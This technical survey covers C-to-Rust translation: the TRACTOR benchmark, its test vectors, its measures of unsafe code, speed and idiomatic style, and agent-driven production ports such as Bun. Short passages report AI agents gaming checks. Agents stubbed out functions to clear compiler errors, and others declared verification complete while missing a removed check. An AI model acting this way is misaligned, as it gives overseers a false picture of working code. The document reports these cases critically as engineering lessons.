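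TRACTOR began in June 2025 with six teams. Their approaches range from machine learning to programming-language theory, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* by Dan Wallach (2026), the programme's manager. Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) reports that one team, from four universities, received $5 million. The software research company Galois and its partners are building a translator that rewrites C in small steps and a second tool that compares the result with the original, according to Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*. Wallach argues that the owners of a C program will give it up only if they see evidence that the Rust version is equivalent, which he calls a high bar.

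MIT Lincoln Laboratory chooses the test programs, sets the measures and evaluates the teams' translators, but doesn't compete itself. This independence helps because most researchers who translate C to Rust have designed their own checks, and the re-test described earlier showed how much such checks can miss. The laboratory's public benchmark has four measures, which Okhravi and colleagues list in rough order of importance: correctness, safety, performance and how idiomatic the code is.

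### Two batteries and three projects

A battery is a set of small C programs and libraries that exercise particular features of the language. Lincoln Laboratory took some of the programs and libraries from real projects and wrote others, partly with a language model's help. In the version tested in *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026), the median length of the real-world programs is about 40 lines in Battery 01 and 485 in Battery 02.

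| C feature | Battery 01 | Battery 02 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Fixed-size data only | Memory that the program requests and releases itself, sometimes in different functions |
| Pointers | To variables and into arrays | Pointers to data of unknown type, and several pointers that can change the same object |
| Function calls | Ordinary calls | Calls through stored function pointers |
| Errors | Return values and error codes | `goto` jumps to clean-up code |
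| Data types | Simple structures | Reading the same bytes as different types |
| Outside the program | Standard library calls | Files, directories and settings from the environment |

Battery 01 contains C that fits easily into Rust's type system, so a translator can often proceed almost line by line. This is much harder to do safely in Battery 02, where two parts of a program can hold pointers to the same object and both write to it. Safe Rust normally allows only one reference that can change an object at a time, so the translator has to decide which part owns the object and how the other reaches it. Battery 02 also has a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, which are written to hide what they really do. It still excludes parallel code, inline assembly and objects that own one another in a circle.

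The three milestone projects are larger, and the evaluators modified all of them:

- Perlin noise is a 380-line library that generates textures for computer graphics, mostly with floating-point arithmetic.
- SPHINCS+ creates digital signatures. Its 6,611 lines of C can build 128 different versions, depending on the settings, and one wrong bit spoils a signature.
- The third project is a version of libgit2, a library that implements Git, with about 100,000 lines. The evaluators removed its internal memory pool, which leaves data structures whose ownership a translator can work out.

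Nothing in the set lies between 6,611 and roughly 100,000 lines, so the projects can't show at what size translators begin to fail.

### How the evaluators test behaviour

Each program comes with test vectors, files that each list an input and the expected result. For a command-line program, a vector gives the arguments, typed input and environment settings, then the expected output, error messages and return code. The expected output can be a pattern instead of exact text, which helps when floating-point results differ in the last digit.

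Libraries need a different method because they often print nothing. For a C function that reverses an array in place, the test vector lists [1, 2, 3] as the state before the call and [3, 2, 1] as the state after it. A harness loads the compiled library, calls the function by its C name, and compares the resulting array with the expected one. The same harness works on the C original and the Rust translation only if the Rust library offers the same function names and argument types, which also lets existing C programs use the new library.

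For programs that change files, a setup script prepares a folder, and a monitoring tool called Falco records the changes.

Lincoln Laboratory released some of the programs to the teams six months before an evaluation and held back others. The translators receive no test vectors for either kind. Both batteries are now public, so newer models may have trained on them. Schesch and Ernst also acknowledge that they tuned their translator's prompts on the programs they reported results for.

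Even hidden test vectors miss errors. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* covers 149 of the translations that ACTOR, Schesch and Ernst's system, produced from TRACTOR programs. Of these, 36 were defective, and 26 of the 36 had passed all their test vectors, which is at least 17% of the re-tested translations that had passed. Fourteen of the 26 differed from the original only in how they read numbers. For example, C's `scanf` accepts " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's usual parsing function rejects it. The true number of defects is probably higher, because the re-test caught only about 42% of the bugs its author planted to measure it.

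### Undefined behaviour

C leaves the result of some operations undefined, which means that the compiler may produce a program that does anything at all. Here is a variation on an example from Wallach's talk:

```c
int main(int argc, char **argv) {
    char typed[8];
    int allowed = 0;
    strcpy(typed, argv[1]);
    if (strcmp(typed, "sunshine") == 0) allowed = 1;
    if (allowed) printf("Welcome!\n");
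}
```

`strcpy` copies the user's password into `typed` without checking that it fits. A wrong twelve-letter password runs past the end of the array, which is undefined behaviour. If the compiler placed `allowed` directly after `typed`, the extra letters overwrite it with a nonzero value, and the program lets the user in. With a different layout, the program might print nothing or crash.

Even the correct password, "sunshine", is a problem. It has eight letters, and C adds a zero byte to mark the end of a string, so the copy needs nine bytes. The program will usually appear to work, because that zero byte may land on a variable that is already zero.

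A translator can do three things with the twelve-letter password. Assume that the compiled C program prints the welcome message:

| Choice | What the Rust program does |
|---|---|
| Preserve the behaviour | Prints "Welcome!" |
| Reject the input | Stops with an error |
| Silently change the behaviour | Treats it like any other wrong password |

Okhravi and colleagues consider silently changing the program's behaviour the worst choice in general, because nobody decided to change it. Preserving the behaviour gives up some of the safety but matches the original. The translation can also reject the input, through either an explicit check or Rust's own checks. Okhravi and colleagues leave open which response is best.

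The password program shows why this is hard to settle. Google's Gemini translated Wallach's version into Rust that compares the whole password and admits only people who enter it correctly, and Wallach says it did the job perfectly. Gemini also silently changed what happens to long passwords. A user would want that change here, but in a program that other software depends on, an unannounced change could break something.

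Lincoln Laboratory scores translations against the compiled C program, a rule it sums up as "C means what LLVM does". LLVM is the compiler on the test machine. On its own, this rule would require a translation to admit the user with the long wrong password if the C program always does.

The automatic scoring skips any test vector that the evaluators have marked as involving undefined behaviour, and they assess those cases separately and informally. This avoids rewarding a translator for copying a security hole, but only if someone has noticed the undefined behaviour. Schesch and Ernst attribute three of ACTOR's failures to undefined behaviour, one of them in a program that writes past the end of an array. They argue that no Rust program can be guaranteed to reproduce the results of such behaviour, because those results may depend on the compiler, the operating system and the processor.

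The re-test's author used a stricter automatic filter. A difference counted only if the C program ran on that input under two compilers without triggering sanitizers, which are tools that detect many kinds of undefined behaviour. It also had to give the same result at three levels of compiler optimisation and with two ways of representing characters. The filter missed two cases, which the author excluded by hand. One program read leftover data from the stack, and the other passed a number that was too large to a function that converts text to integers.

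Such a filter is better than matching one compiled program for finding translation errors, but it can discard important inputs. In the password program, it would probably exclude "sunshine", the only password that should work.

### Counting unsafe operations

The simplest way to measure unsafe Rust is to count the lines inside functions or blocks marked `unsafe`, but the count depends heavily on where the programmer puts the keyword. If 100 lines of code dereference one raw pointer, marking all of them gives 100 unsafe lines and marking only the line with the dereference gives one, although the two programs are equally risky.

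Lincoln Laboratory therefore modified the Rust compiler to list the operations that need an unsafe context. These include dereferencing a raw pointer, calling an unsafe function, using inline assembly and accessing mutable global variables. Both versions of the 100-line block would then have a count of one.

Researchers use several other measures, so their figures are hard to compare. Farrukh and colleagues count unsafe lines, raw-pointer declarations and raw-pointer dereferences. Their system's translation of one library declares 44 raw pointers but has no unsafe lines, which is possible because Rust requires `unsafe` for dereferencing a raw pointer but not for declaring one. Schesch and Ernst counted 14,791 unsafe constructs in ACTOR's translations, but 40% were raw-pointer types in function signatures and conversions. Lincoln Laboratory's count would probably exclude most of that 40%.

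The percentage of unsafe lines can also be misleading. On the real-world programs in Battery 01, 38% of ACTOR's lines were unsafe, compared with 33% of C2Rust's. But ACTOR wrote about 3,000 lines and C2Rust about 9,000, so ACTOR's output had roughly 1,100 unsafe lines and C2Rust's roughly 3,000.

A count also can't show whether an unsafe operation was necessary. Every library translation in TRACTOR needs some unsafe code, because C callers pass raw pointers. The usual solution is a thin wrapper that converts the C values to Rust types and calls a safe function. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern during translation, giving each function an unsafe wrapper and a safe inner function so that the rest of the program can keep calling the old interface. Once the safe versions work, a tool changes the callers to use them directly and deletes the wrappers. An agent then works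 on the remaining unsafe code. The paper reports large reductions in unsafe constructs across 15 programs with 197,706 lines in total. A TRACTOR library can't remove all its wrappers, because its C callers need the outermost ones.

One TRACTOR team's translation had a safe function that its wrapper never called. The wrapper contained a complete second version of the function in unsafe code. Here is a small invented example of the same problem, for a C function that counts the zeros in an array:

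```rust
fn zeros(values: &[i32]) -> usize {
    values.iter().filter(|&&v| v == 0).count()
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn count_zeros(p: *const i32, n: usize) -> usize {
    let mut found = 0;
    for i in 0..n {
        if unsafe { *p.add(i) } == 0 {
            found += 1;
        }
    }
    found
}
```

C programs call `count_zeros`, which does all the work through raw pointers, and `zeros` never runs. The tests can't detect this because the answers are correct. The unsafe count also helps little. It is two here, for moving the pointer and dereferencing it, and a proper wrapper would still need one unsafe call to turn the pointer and length into a Rust slice.

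Okhravi and colleagues say that telling a real wrapper from one that contains the program's logic can't be automated. That seems right in general, but this case is easier. The Rust compiler warns about private functions that nothing calls, unless the author switches off the warning, and a coverage tool would show that `zeros` never ran. Neither check would catch a wrapper that calls the safe function and ignores its result.

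### Speed and memory

Lincoln Laboratory also records running time, processor instructions and memory use for the C and Rust versions. Its benchmarking script does some warm-up runs, then runs the tests in random order, so that data already loaded by the processor doesn't favour one version. The evaluators also measure translation speed in thousands of lines of C per hour, including the time the cloud service takes to start up and shut down.

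The batteries are probably a poor test of speed. Starting a 30-line program may take longer than running its code, and the memory tool sometimes reports nothing if a program finishes too quickly. The milestone projects should give more useful results.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Performance Go?*, measured speed on 20 real C projects that C2Rust had translated. They timed complete tasks, such as compressing a set of files, and repeated short ones until each measurement lasted at least half a second. They ran the C and Rust versions in pairs, alternating which went first, and took the median of about 30 pairs. The overhead is

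(t_R − t_C) / t_C,

where t_R and t_C are the running times of the Rust and C versions. On eight projects that they studied in detail, the Rust version was more than 3% slower on 12 of 19 tasks. On eight of those it was more than 25% slower, and the worst case was 62.2%.

To find the causes, the researchers split the running time into three factors:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction × length of a cycle.

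With the processor's speed fixed, only the number of instructions and the average cycles per instruction can differ. If a translation runs 20% more instructions and each takes 10% more cycles on average, it takes 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32 times as long. Yuan and colleagues traced the slowdowns to nine recurring problems. Some made the program do extra work, such as checking that an array index is in range. Converting floating-point numbers to integers can also take extra instructions, because Rust returns the largest integer that fits when the number is too large, while C leaves the result undefined. In other cases the compiler could not apply an optimisation that it had applied to the C.

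Most of this loss seems avoidable. The researchers gave a language model rules for the nine problems and had it rewrite the slow parts of 12 other projects, keeping a change only if the outputs still matched and the program ran faster. The Rust became faster on 40 of 41 tasks and beat the original C on 18. The coding agent Codex, working without the rules, changed the output on four tasks. These results are for C2Rust's output, which stays close to the C, so they don't show how fast a redesigned Rust program would be.

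### How the teams did

Lincoln Laboratory publishes the teams' results on its website, separately from the benchmark description. Farrukh and colleagues quote an average pass rate of 82.2% from the official evaluation of Battery 01. The best team reached 98.7% and the weakest 48.0%. Wallach thought it was too early to call any team a winner or loser.

Farrukh and colleagues also ran their own system, ORBIT, on 13 of the programs that the six teams had found hardest. ORBIT passed nine (69%), while the teams together had passed 38 of 78 attempts (49%). The comparison favours ORBIT because the researchers chose programs on which the teams had done badly. Two of ORBIT's errors came from library functions that look equivalent but aren't. For example, C's `fputs` stops at the first zero byte, while the Rust function ORBIT used writes everything.

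Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR and C2Rust on both batteries and the first two projects. ACTOR is a set of instructions for ordinary coding agents, which translate the program and then test the translation against the original C. The table shows how many cases each system passed, with ACTOR run in two harnesses.

| Part of the benchmark | Cases | ACTOR in Kiro | ACTOR in Claude Code | C2Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
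| Battery 01 | 123 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| Battery 02 | 86 | 73 | 79 | 80 |
| Perlin noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SPHINCS+ | 128 | 128 | 116 | 0 |
| Total | 338 | 325 | 319 | 204 |

ACTOR's much higher overall accuracy than C2Rust's comes entirely from SPHINCS+, which counts 128 times because it can be built in 128 versions. C2Rust failed all of them because two of the project's files declare the same function with different return types. If SPHINCS+ counted as one project, C2Rust would pass 204 of 211 cases and ACTOR in Kiro 198. A transpiler that copies C's structure is therefore hard to beat on behaviour alone, at least for small programs. ACTOR's code is safer overall, but about half of its lines are still unsafe.

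The libgit2 project separated the teams much more clearly. According to Schesch and Ernst, the evaluators reported that "only one out of six teams produced something even close to correct" and identified that team as ACTOR.

In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Intel's Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2 and a command-line program that uses it, one function or data type at a time. They deliberately gave the model compiler errors but no tests. The translation cost around $2,500, or about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces. The result compiled and had no unsafe blocks. `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was that the code compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. The model had also left some file functions as empty stubs, which the compiler accepted.

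Repairing the translation took another $6.50 and eight hours of a developer's time with a coding agent. Afterwards, the official benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. Those checks cover only a small part of what libgit2 does. On Battery 02, the same system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test on 73 of 80 projects without test feedback, and on 75 when the model was given test results as it worked.

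## 2025 to 2026: measuring whether translated code is idiomatic

Idiomaticity is the hardest of TRACTOR's four measures to quantify. Okhravi and colleagues define it as how far code follows Rust's conventions and uses what the language provides, such as ownership, pattern matching and the standard library. Writing idiomatic code can prevent bugs.

One C program that Dehghan and colleagues translated with Rustine stores data in a block of memory and doubles the block when it fills up. Rustine copied this design, including the raw pointers, and mishandled the memory. Its automatic debugging could not fix the bug. A developer then fixed it by replacing the raw pointers with `Vec`, Rust's growable list, which does the resizing itself.

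Idiomatic code is also easier to read. Okhravi and colleagues compare three programs that print "Hello World". These are the lines that do the printing, first in C, then in the Rust a skilled developer would write, then in C2Rust's output:

```
printf("Hello World\n");
println!("Hello World");
printf(b"Hello World\n\0" as *const u8 as *const libc::c_char);
```

The natural Rust program is three lines long, and C2Rust's is eleven. C2Rust's version declares C's `printf` function, puts the call inside an unsafe function that returns a C integer, and starts with a line that turns off seven kinds of compiler warning.

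### Clippy warnings

Most researchers measure idiomaticity with Clippy, Rust's official linter. A linter reads source code without running it and warns about known bad patterns. TRACTOR's evaluators use five groups of Clippy's rules: correctness, suspicious code, complexity, performance and style. One style rule flags a `return` at the end of a function, where Rust doesn't need it.

Longer programs get more warnings, so researchers usually divide the count by the number of lines. Dividing by lines of Rust rewards padding, just as percentages of unsafe lines do. Suppose one translator turns 1,000 lines of C into 900 lines of Rust with 90 warnings, and another turns them into 3,000 lines with 150. Per 1,000 lines of Rust, they have 100 and 50 warnings, so the bloated translation looks twice as good. Dehghan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by the growth in size:

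(L_Rust / L_C) × (1,000 × W / L_Rust) = 1,000 × W / L_C

W is the number of warnings, and each L is the length of one of the two programs. The length of the Rust program cancels out, leaving the number of warnings per 1,000 lines of C. In the example, the two values are 90 and 150. By this measure, Rustine's translations had fewer warnings than those of the six earlier tools in the comparison.

Clippy is biased against Rustine, so this lead is probably real. Its rules describe mistakes in ordinary Rust and often don't apply to C written in Rust syntax. In one program, Clippy gave no performance warning when C2Rust copied a buffer through raw pointers, but it suggested a faster built-in method when Rustine copied the buffer with a safe loop. Tools that build on C2Rust had almost no performance warnings.

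Clippy also flags harmless code left over from the C original. C programmers usually store lengths as signed integers and check that they are not negative. Rustine changed the lengths to unsigned integers, which can't be negative, but kept the checks. Clippy reported these checks as correctness warnings. Dehghan and colleagues found that most of Rustine's correctness warnings were false alarms or acceptable trade-offs.

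Rust programmers can silence a warning for one piece of code by writing `#[allow(...)]` above it, and by convention they explain why in a comment. Writing `#![allow(...)]` at the top of a file silences the warning throughout the file. Okhravi and colleagues have seen translations that silence warnings across a whole project, which hides problems that should count. Their automatic score can't distinguish a justified exception from a blanket one, so a translator can improve its score just by adding these lines. C2Rust suppresses Clippy warnings by default, and Dehghan and colleagues had to change its settings to get a fair count.

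Okhravi and colleagues give another reason not to rely on warning counts, citing a study that found only a weak negative correlation between them and human scores. In that study, Perretta, Weimer and DeOrio (2019), in *Human vs. Automated Coding Style Grading in Computing Education*, examined 621 C++ assignments from one university course, so the evidence does not come from Rust or Clippy. They compared four automatic checks with graders' marks for the same fault:

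| Graders' criterion | Automatic check | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Line length | Lines over 90 characters | −0.22 |
| Nesting | Deeply nested blocks | −0.21 |
| Use of helper functions | Long functions | −0.07 |
| Use of helper functions | Duplicated code | −0.12 |

A correlation of −0.22 means the linter's warnings account for about 5% of the variation in marks. But Perretta and colleagues blame the graders more than the tools. Whether a line is too long is objective, and the linter measures it exactly. For simple rules like this one, their results favour the linter over the graders.

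### Casts, complexity and readability scores

A type cast explicitly converts a value from one type to another. C converts between most number types automatically, while Rust requires explicit conversions, so a translation that keeps C's types has many casts. For the largest program in the Rustine comparison, C2Rust's translation had 22,861 casts in unsafe code and Rustine's had 16. That difference is large enough to be meaningful, but a small one may not be, because some programs need casts. A low count also doesn't show that the types suit the problem.

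Cyclomatic complexity measures the number of paths through a function, starting at 1 and adding 1 for each branch or loop. TRACTOR's evaluators average this score over the functions in the C program and over those in its translation. Every function in both Rust versions of "Hello World" scores 1, so the measure does not distinguish the natural program from C2Rust's. A translator can also lower the average by adding trivial functions.

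Readability indices combine several counts. Halstead volume is N × log₂ n, where N is the number of operators and operands in the code and n is the number of different ones. The Software Engineering Institute's maintainability index builds on it:

MI = 171 − 5.2 log₂ V − 0.23 G − 16.2 log₂ L + 50 sin √(2.4c)

V is the Halstead volume, G the cyclomatic complexity, L the number of lines and c the share of lines with comments. Higher scores are supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 16.2 points, even if the longer version is clearer. Comments raise the score regardless of their content, and increasing their share from 9% to 13% adds about four points.

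Rustine's translations scored better than the other tools' on cognitive complexity, which is similar to cyclomatic complexity but penalises nesting. They also scored better on Halstead measures and the maintainability index than every tool except RustMamp, which was only slightly better than Rustine on the Halstead measure.

### The TRACTOR rubric

None of these measures shows whether names make sense or whether the program's structure suits Rust, so TRACTOR also uses human graders. Under the recommended procedure, graders first read the C program and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. They then score the translation separately, cite code to justify each score, and discuss any large disagreements.

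Graders score six dimensions from 1 to 5. Levels 1, 3 and 5 are anchors with general descriptions. At level 1, the code has several known bad habits and a reviewer would reject it. At level 3, it uses the common idioms correctly, with occasional lapses that a reviewer would catch. At level 5, a reader could learn Rust's idioms from it. Code that falls between two anchors gets a 2 or a 4. The rubric also has descriptions for each dimension, summarised here:

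| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project structure | One large file, unused dependencies, no real tests | Standard layout, clean formatting, build instructions | A template for similar projects |
| Ownership and data flow | Copies data everywhere to satisfy the compiler | Mostly borrows data, with the odd needless copy | Ownership redesigned to fit the problem |
| Errors and unsafe code | Crashes in normal use, unexplained unsafe blocks | Typed errors, each unsafe block small and justified | No unsafe code, or documentation fit for an audit |
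| Types and abstractions | Unexplained numbers, true-or-false flags | Types that carry meaning | An interface that is almost impossible to misuse |
| Expression and control flow | C-style loops, deep nesting | Iterators and pattern matching where they help | Every construct clearly chosen |
| Interface, names and documentation | Unusable without reading the source | Conventional names, documented public functions | Documentation that teaches the interface |

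If Clippy reports anything from its correctness or suspicious groups, the translation can get at most 2 for errors and unsafe code until someone resolves the warning. A finding from another tool that suggests undefined behaviour lowers the cap to 1. Okhravi and colleagues describe the correctness group as free of false positives, but Dehghan and colleagues found many false positives in Rustine's output. Under this rule, a pointless check that a length is not negative would cap a translation's score for error handling, even if the translation handled errors perfectly.

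To see how the grading works, take this invented translation of a C function that adds up the positive amounts in a list:

```rust
fn total_paid(amounts: &[i64]) -> i64 {
    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 0..amounts.len() {
        if amounts[i] > 0 {
            total += amounts[i];
        }
    }
    total
}
```

The function has two of the faults listed for level 1 under expression and control flow. It steps through the list by index, as C code does, and it adds up the total by hand where an iterator would do. A strict grader would give it a 1. But few reviewers would reject a function this clear, and a lenient grader might treat these faults as occasional lapses and give it a 3.

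Writing `for amount in amounts` removes the index, and Clippy would then have nothing to report. One of the two faults remains, so the strict grader might now give it a 2. An experienced Rust programmer might write the whole body as one line:

```rust
amounts.iter().filter(|&&a| a > 0).sum()
```

This deserves at least a 3, but a single line is little evidence for choosing between 3, 4 and 5. Graders therefore need to judge a whole project to see whether the good choices are consistent.

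### Three translators and human programmers

Human translations show what scores a good translator should be able to reach. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin et al., 2026) compares four Rust versions of each of seven GNU command-line utilities, including `cat`, `pwd` and `tail`. C2Rust produced the first version. C2SaferRust produced the second by having a language model rewrite C2Rust's output in small pieces. TranslationGym produced the third by having a model translate the C directly, one function at a time, and repair the Rust using compiler errors and test results. Volunteers in an open-source project wrote the fourth by hand.

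The researchers sorted Clippy's 803 rules into 18 categories, eight for internal quality, such as naming, documentation and redundant code, and ten for external quality, such as memory safety, speed and the risk of a crash. They also asked GPT-4o to look for problems in the same categories.

According to Clippy, C2Rust's code was mostly misleading, hard to read or redundant, and C2SaferRust's was only slightly better. TranslationGym nearly eliminated misleading and hard-to-read code, but its rate of redundant-code warnings was about ten times that of any other version. The human translations had the fewest warnings in most of the internal categories, but they still had documentation problems.

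Tadesse and colleagues divided the number of warnings by lines of Rust, which favours C2Rust because its output is longer. Its versions of the seven programs total 65,117 lines and the human versions 10,465, so at equal warnings per line C2Rust would have about six times as many warnings. The human versions still did better on this measure, so that conclusion holds. TranslationGym's redundancy problem also remains after correcting for length, because its programs are about a third as long as C2Rust's.

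The statistical tests found no significant difference between TranslationGym and the human programmers, but with only seven programs they could easily have missed one.

Improving one aspect of a translation sometimes made another worse. One C2Rust function reads a file name through a raw pointer, and its signature is marked `unsafe` because callers must pass a valid pointer. C2SaferRust rewrote the function with Rust's string types and removed `unsafe` from the signature. The code looks safer, but the function still reads the raw pointer and callers no longer get a warning.

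Better code can also trigger more warnings. TranslationGym replaced a global pointer with a small wrapper type that controls access to it, and Clippy flagged the new type for lacking a standard default value. Clippy also flagged a human programmer's detailed explanation of why one function uses a fast copying method, because the first paragraph was too long, but it did not flag TranslationGym's minimal comments.

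Clippy reported nothing for any version in four of the external categories: compatibility, error handling, risk of crashes and thread safety. In one case, C2Rust's code passed a shared global variable to a function in a way that could corrupt data if two threads used it at once. Clippy reported only that the function's documentation lacked a safety section, while GPT-4o identified the threading risk.

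GPT-4o's extra warnings are harder to assess. These utilities run on a single thread, so two threads can't corrupt the variable unless someone changes the program. The researchers don't report how many of GPT-4o's warnings were correct, so its list may be longer partly because it raises more false alarms.

### Translating from a description

A model given C code to translate into Rust tends to write C in Rust syntax. In November 2026, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues tested in *Beyond Source Code* whether an English description of the program would help. They gave GPT-5.2 the code, the description, or both for 300 C programs from CodeNet averaging about 65 lines.

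A model wrote each description under nine headings, such as inputs, outputs and error handling. The researchers instructed it to describe what the program guarantees and leave out variable names and code structure. To check a description, they had the model write a new C program from it and ran that program on the tests. If the program failed, the model diagnosed the problem and revised the description, up to three times. With these revisions, the model correctly translated 286 programs from the description alone, up from 259.

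The table shows the results with checked descriptions. The quality figures cover the 285 programs that passed in all three settings.

| Measure | Code only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests, of 300 | 296 | 286 | 295 |
| Clippy warnings | 1,302 | 552 | 974 |
| Unsafe blocks | 82 | 14 | 22 |
| Type casts | 1,756 | 691 | 884 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per program | 19.7 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
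| Maintainability index | 30.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 |
| Total cost | $4.34 | $17.29 | $17.18 |

Giving the model both reduced the number of correct programs by only one and improved the code on every measure, but it cost about four times as much. Part of the gain in the maintainability index probably comes from the model writing more comments when it had a description.

The researchers also compared the translations with the original C by hand, which gives better evidence that the code improved. Given only the code, the model kept the C variable names in 98% of programs and the manual loops in 91%. It replaced a hand-written algorithm with a cleaner equivalent, such as a library sort instead of a bubble sort, in 1.7% of programs, compared with 90.7% when given only the description and 67.6% when given both.

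These results may not carry over to whole codebases. The programs are short and self-contained, and Tadesse and colleagues say their descriptions omit details such as which part of a program owns a piece of memory. They also checked the descriptions against the same tests used to score the translations, which could have raised the pass rates of translations made with descriptions.

### When idiomatic code changes the output

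Okhravi and colleagues give an example of a conflict between idiom and exact behaviour. A C program uses `M_PI`, C's constant for π, and the Rust translation defines its own copy, `3.14159265358979323846_f32`. Clippy has a rule against this because Rust already has the constant, and the rule is in the correctness group, so the warning would cap a score. The translation uses `allow` to switch the rule off for that one line, with a comment explaining that the output must exactly match the C program's and C does the calculation with 64-bit numbers. Okhravi and colleagues consider this use of `allow` acceptable.

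The explanation in the comment doesn't work. The `_f32` suffix makes the constant a 32-bit number, which holds only about seven significant digits. The long literal and Rust's built-in 32-bit π round to the same stored value, about 3.1415927, so swapping them would change nothing. To match C's 64-bit arithmetic, the translation needs a 64-bit constant, and Rust's built-in one has the same value as `M_PI`. There was no conflict here, which is why graders should check the reasons given for exceptions.

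Idiomatic style would conflict with equivalence if the C programmer had typed 3.14 for pi. Clippy would recommend Rust's constant, which would change the area of a circle of radius 10 from 314 to 314.16. The translation would then fail an equivalence test, even though any reviewer would consider the new answer better.

The November study has a similar case, a C program that finds cube roots by starting from half the input and improving the guess until it is close enough. The first description left out the starting guess, so the model started from 1 and reached a slightly different answer, which was also close enough but didn't match the expected output. The revised description had to specify the starting guess and the formula, which are implementation details the researchers had wanted to leave out. An experienced Rust programmer would probably call the standard library's cube-root function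 and risk failing the same test.

In *SACTOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that idiomatic rewriting often failed. Their system first translates C into Rust that keeps the C interface and may be unsafe, then has a model rewrite it as safe, idiomatic Rust. The program's tests must pass after each step. On 50 programs from CRUST-Bench, GPT-4o got 788 of 966 functions (82%) through the first step. In the 32 programs that completed that step, only 249 of 580 functions (43%) passed the second. Clippy alerts fell from 2.96 per function after the first step to 0.28 after the second, although the second figure covers fewer programs.

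Some of these failures came from the code that connects idiomatic Rust to the C tests, not from the translation. The loss is also smaller with better models. On libogg, a library for a multimedia file format, GPT-4o made 53% of the functions idiomatic and GPT-5 made 78%. The loss is probably even smaller with the models of late 2026, but it has not disappeared, since the only cmark translations that passed every fixed check in SWE Refactor Bench were unsafe transliterations.

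### Human graders and model judges

The graders in Perretta and colleagues' study marked each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Five of the 15 graders gave scores that differed significantly from those of the other ten. One assignment contained 746 lines of duplicated code and still got full marks for its use of helper functions. The graders could often tell clean code from code with some faults, but they could not reliably tell whether code had some faults or many. Perretta and colleagues therefore recommend a two-point scale unless the graders are thoroughly trained.

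TRACTOR's graders score translated code on a five-level scale. They should be more consistent than undergraduates with little training who each marked a different set of assignments, because they agree on a standard first and discuss their differences. But the benchmark report doesn't give figures on how often they agree, and two careful readers could grade the `total_paid` function two levels apart.

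Language models are cheaper graders, but GPT-4o sometimes used categories that weren't among the 18 in its instructions, such as "magic numbers" and "inconsistency". The model judge in SWE Refactor Bench usually agreed with the human raters, but it answered yes-or-no questions about each project, which is easier than choosing between scores of 3 and 4.

Timing programmers as they change the code would be a more direct test of maintainability. Dehghan and colleagues partly did this by asking a developer with more than ten years' experience to fix the Rustine translations that still failed assertions. The developer had not seen the projects before and fully repaired 11 of them in an average of 4.5 hours each, with help from Rustine's debugging tool. Nobody repaired the other tools' translations for comparison, so it is not clear how much the idiomatic code helped.

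## July to November 2026: production translations and how they were verified

Between July and November 2026, several companies described programs that agents had largely translated and that the companies now run in their own products. Two of these translations come to about 800,000 lines of Rust. The largest project in RepoMod-Bench has 211,000 lines, and agents averaged 15.3% on the benchmark's projects with more than 50,000 lines.

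The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and Anthropic, GitHub and Google all sell the AI they used. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs the engineer who translated it. Bun and Google's library are both open source, so outsiders can at least inspect the code.

| Program | Languages | Size | Main check on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | Existing tests, with over a million assertions |
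| GitHub Copilot runtime | TypeScript to Rust | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | Automated tests and human review of each piece |
| giflib, at Google | C to Rust | About 3,000 lines of C | 30 million real files, then fuzzing |
| Messages API, at Anthropic | Python to Rust | The service that customers use to reach Claude | Comparison on live traffic |
| An internal tool at Anthropic | Python to TypeScript | 165,000 lines of TypeScript | Seven scenarios run on both versions |

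### Bun

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside the browser, and includes a package manager and a test runner. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the old code, written in Zig, had to combine JavaScript's automatic memory management with manual memory management. This kept causing leaks and crashes, many of them from bugs that safe Rust would reject at compile time.

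Bun's tests are written in TypeScript instead of Zig, so nobody had to port them. On Linux, the suite checks about 1.39 million assertions in 60,624 tests.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out which part of the program owned each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. One agent wrote the Rust for each file, two others looked for differences from the Zig, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once.

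None of the code worked at first. Reorganising it into separate packages revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents got rid of these by replacing functions with empty stubs, as had happened in Intel's translation of libgit2. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Once Bun ran, the agents worked through the failing tests. Failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first run on the project's build servers.

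The port took 11 days from start to merge and cost about $165,000 in tokens at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

The new code deliberately follows the old code's structure, which probably made the agents' reviews more dependable. In *Agent Refactor Reporting*, Rank One Labs removed one behavioural check from finished changes to a TypeScript codebase and asked agents to verify the work. When the change had only moved code, the agents restored the check in 36 of 36 sessions. When it had rewritten 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74 and often declared the work complete. The changes stayed within one language, so the figures may not carry over to translation, but they suggest that reviewers do much better when each old line has a visible counterpart.

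Every test passed before the merge, and Sumner checked that none had been skipped. Users and developers still found 19 regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, simplified:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

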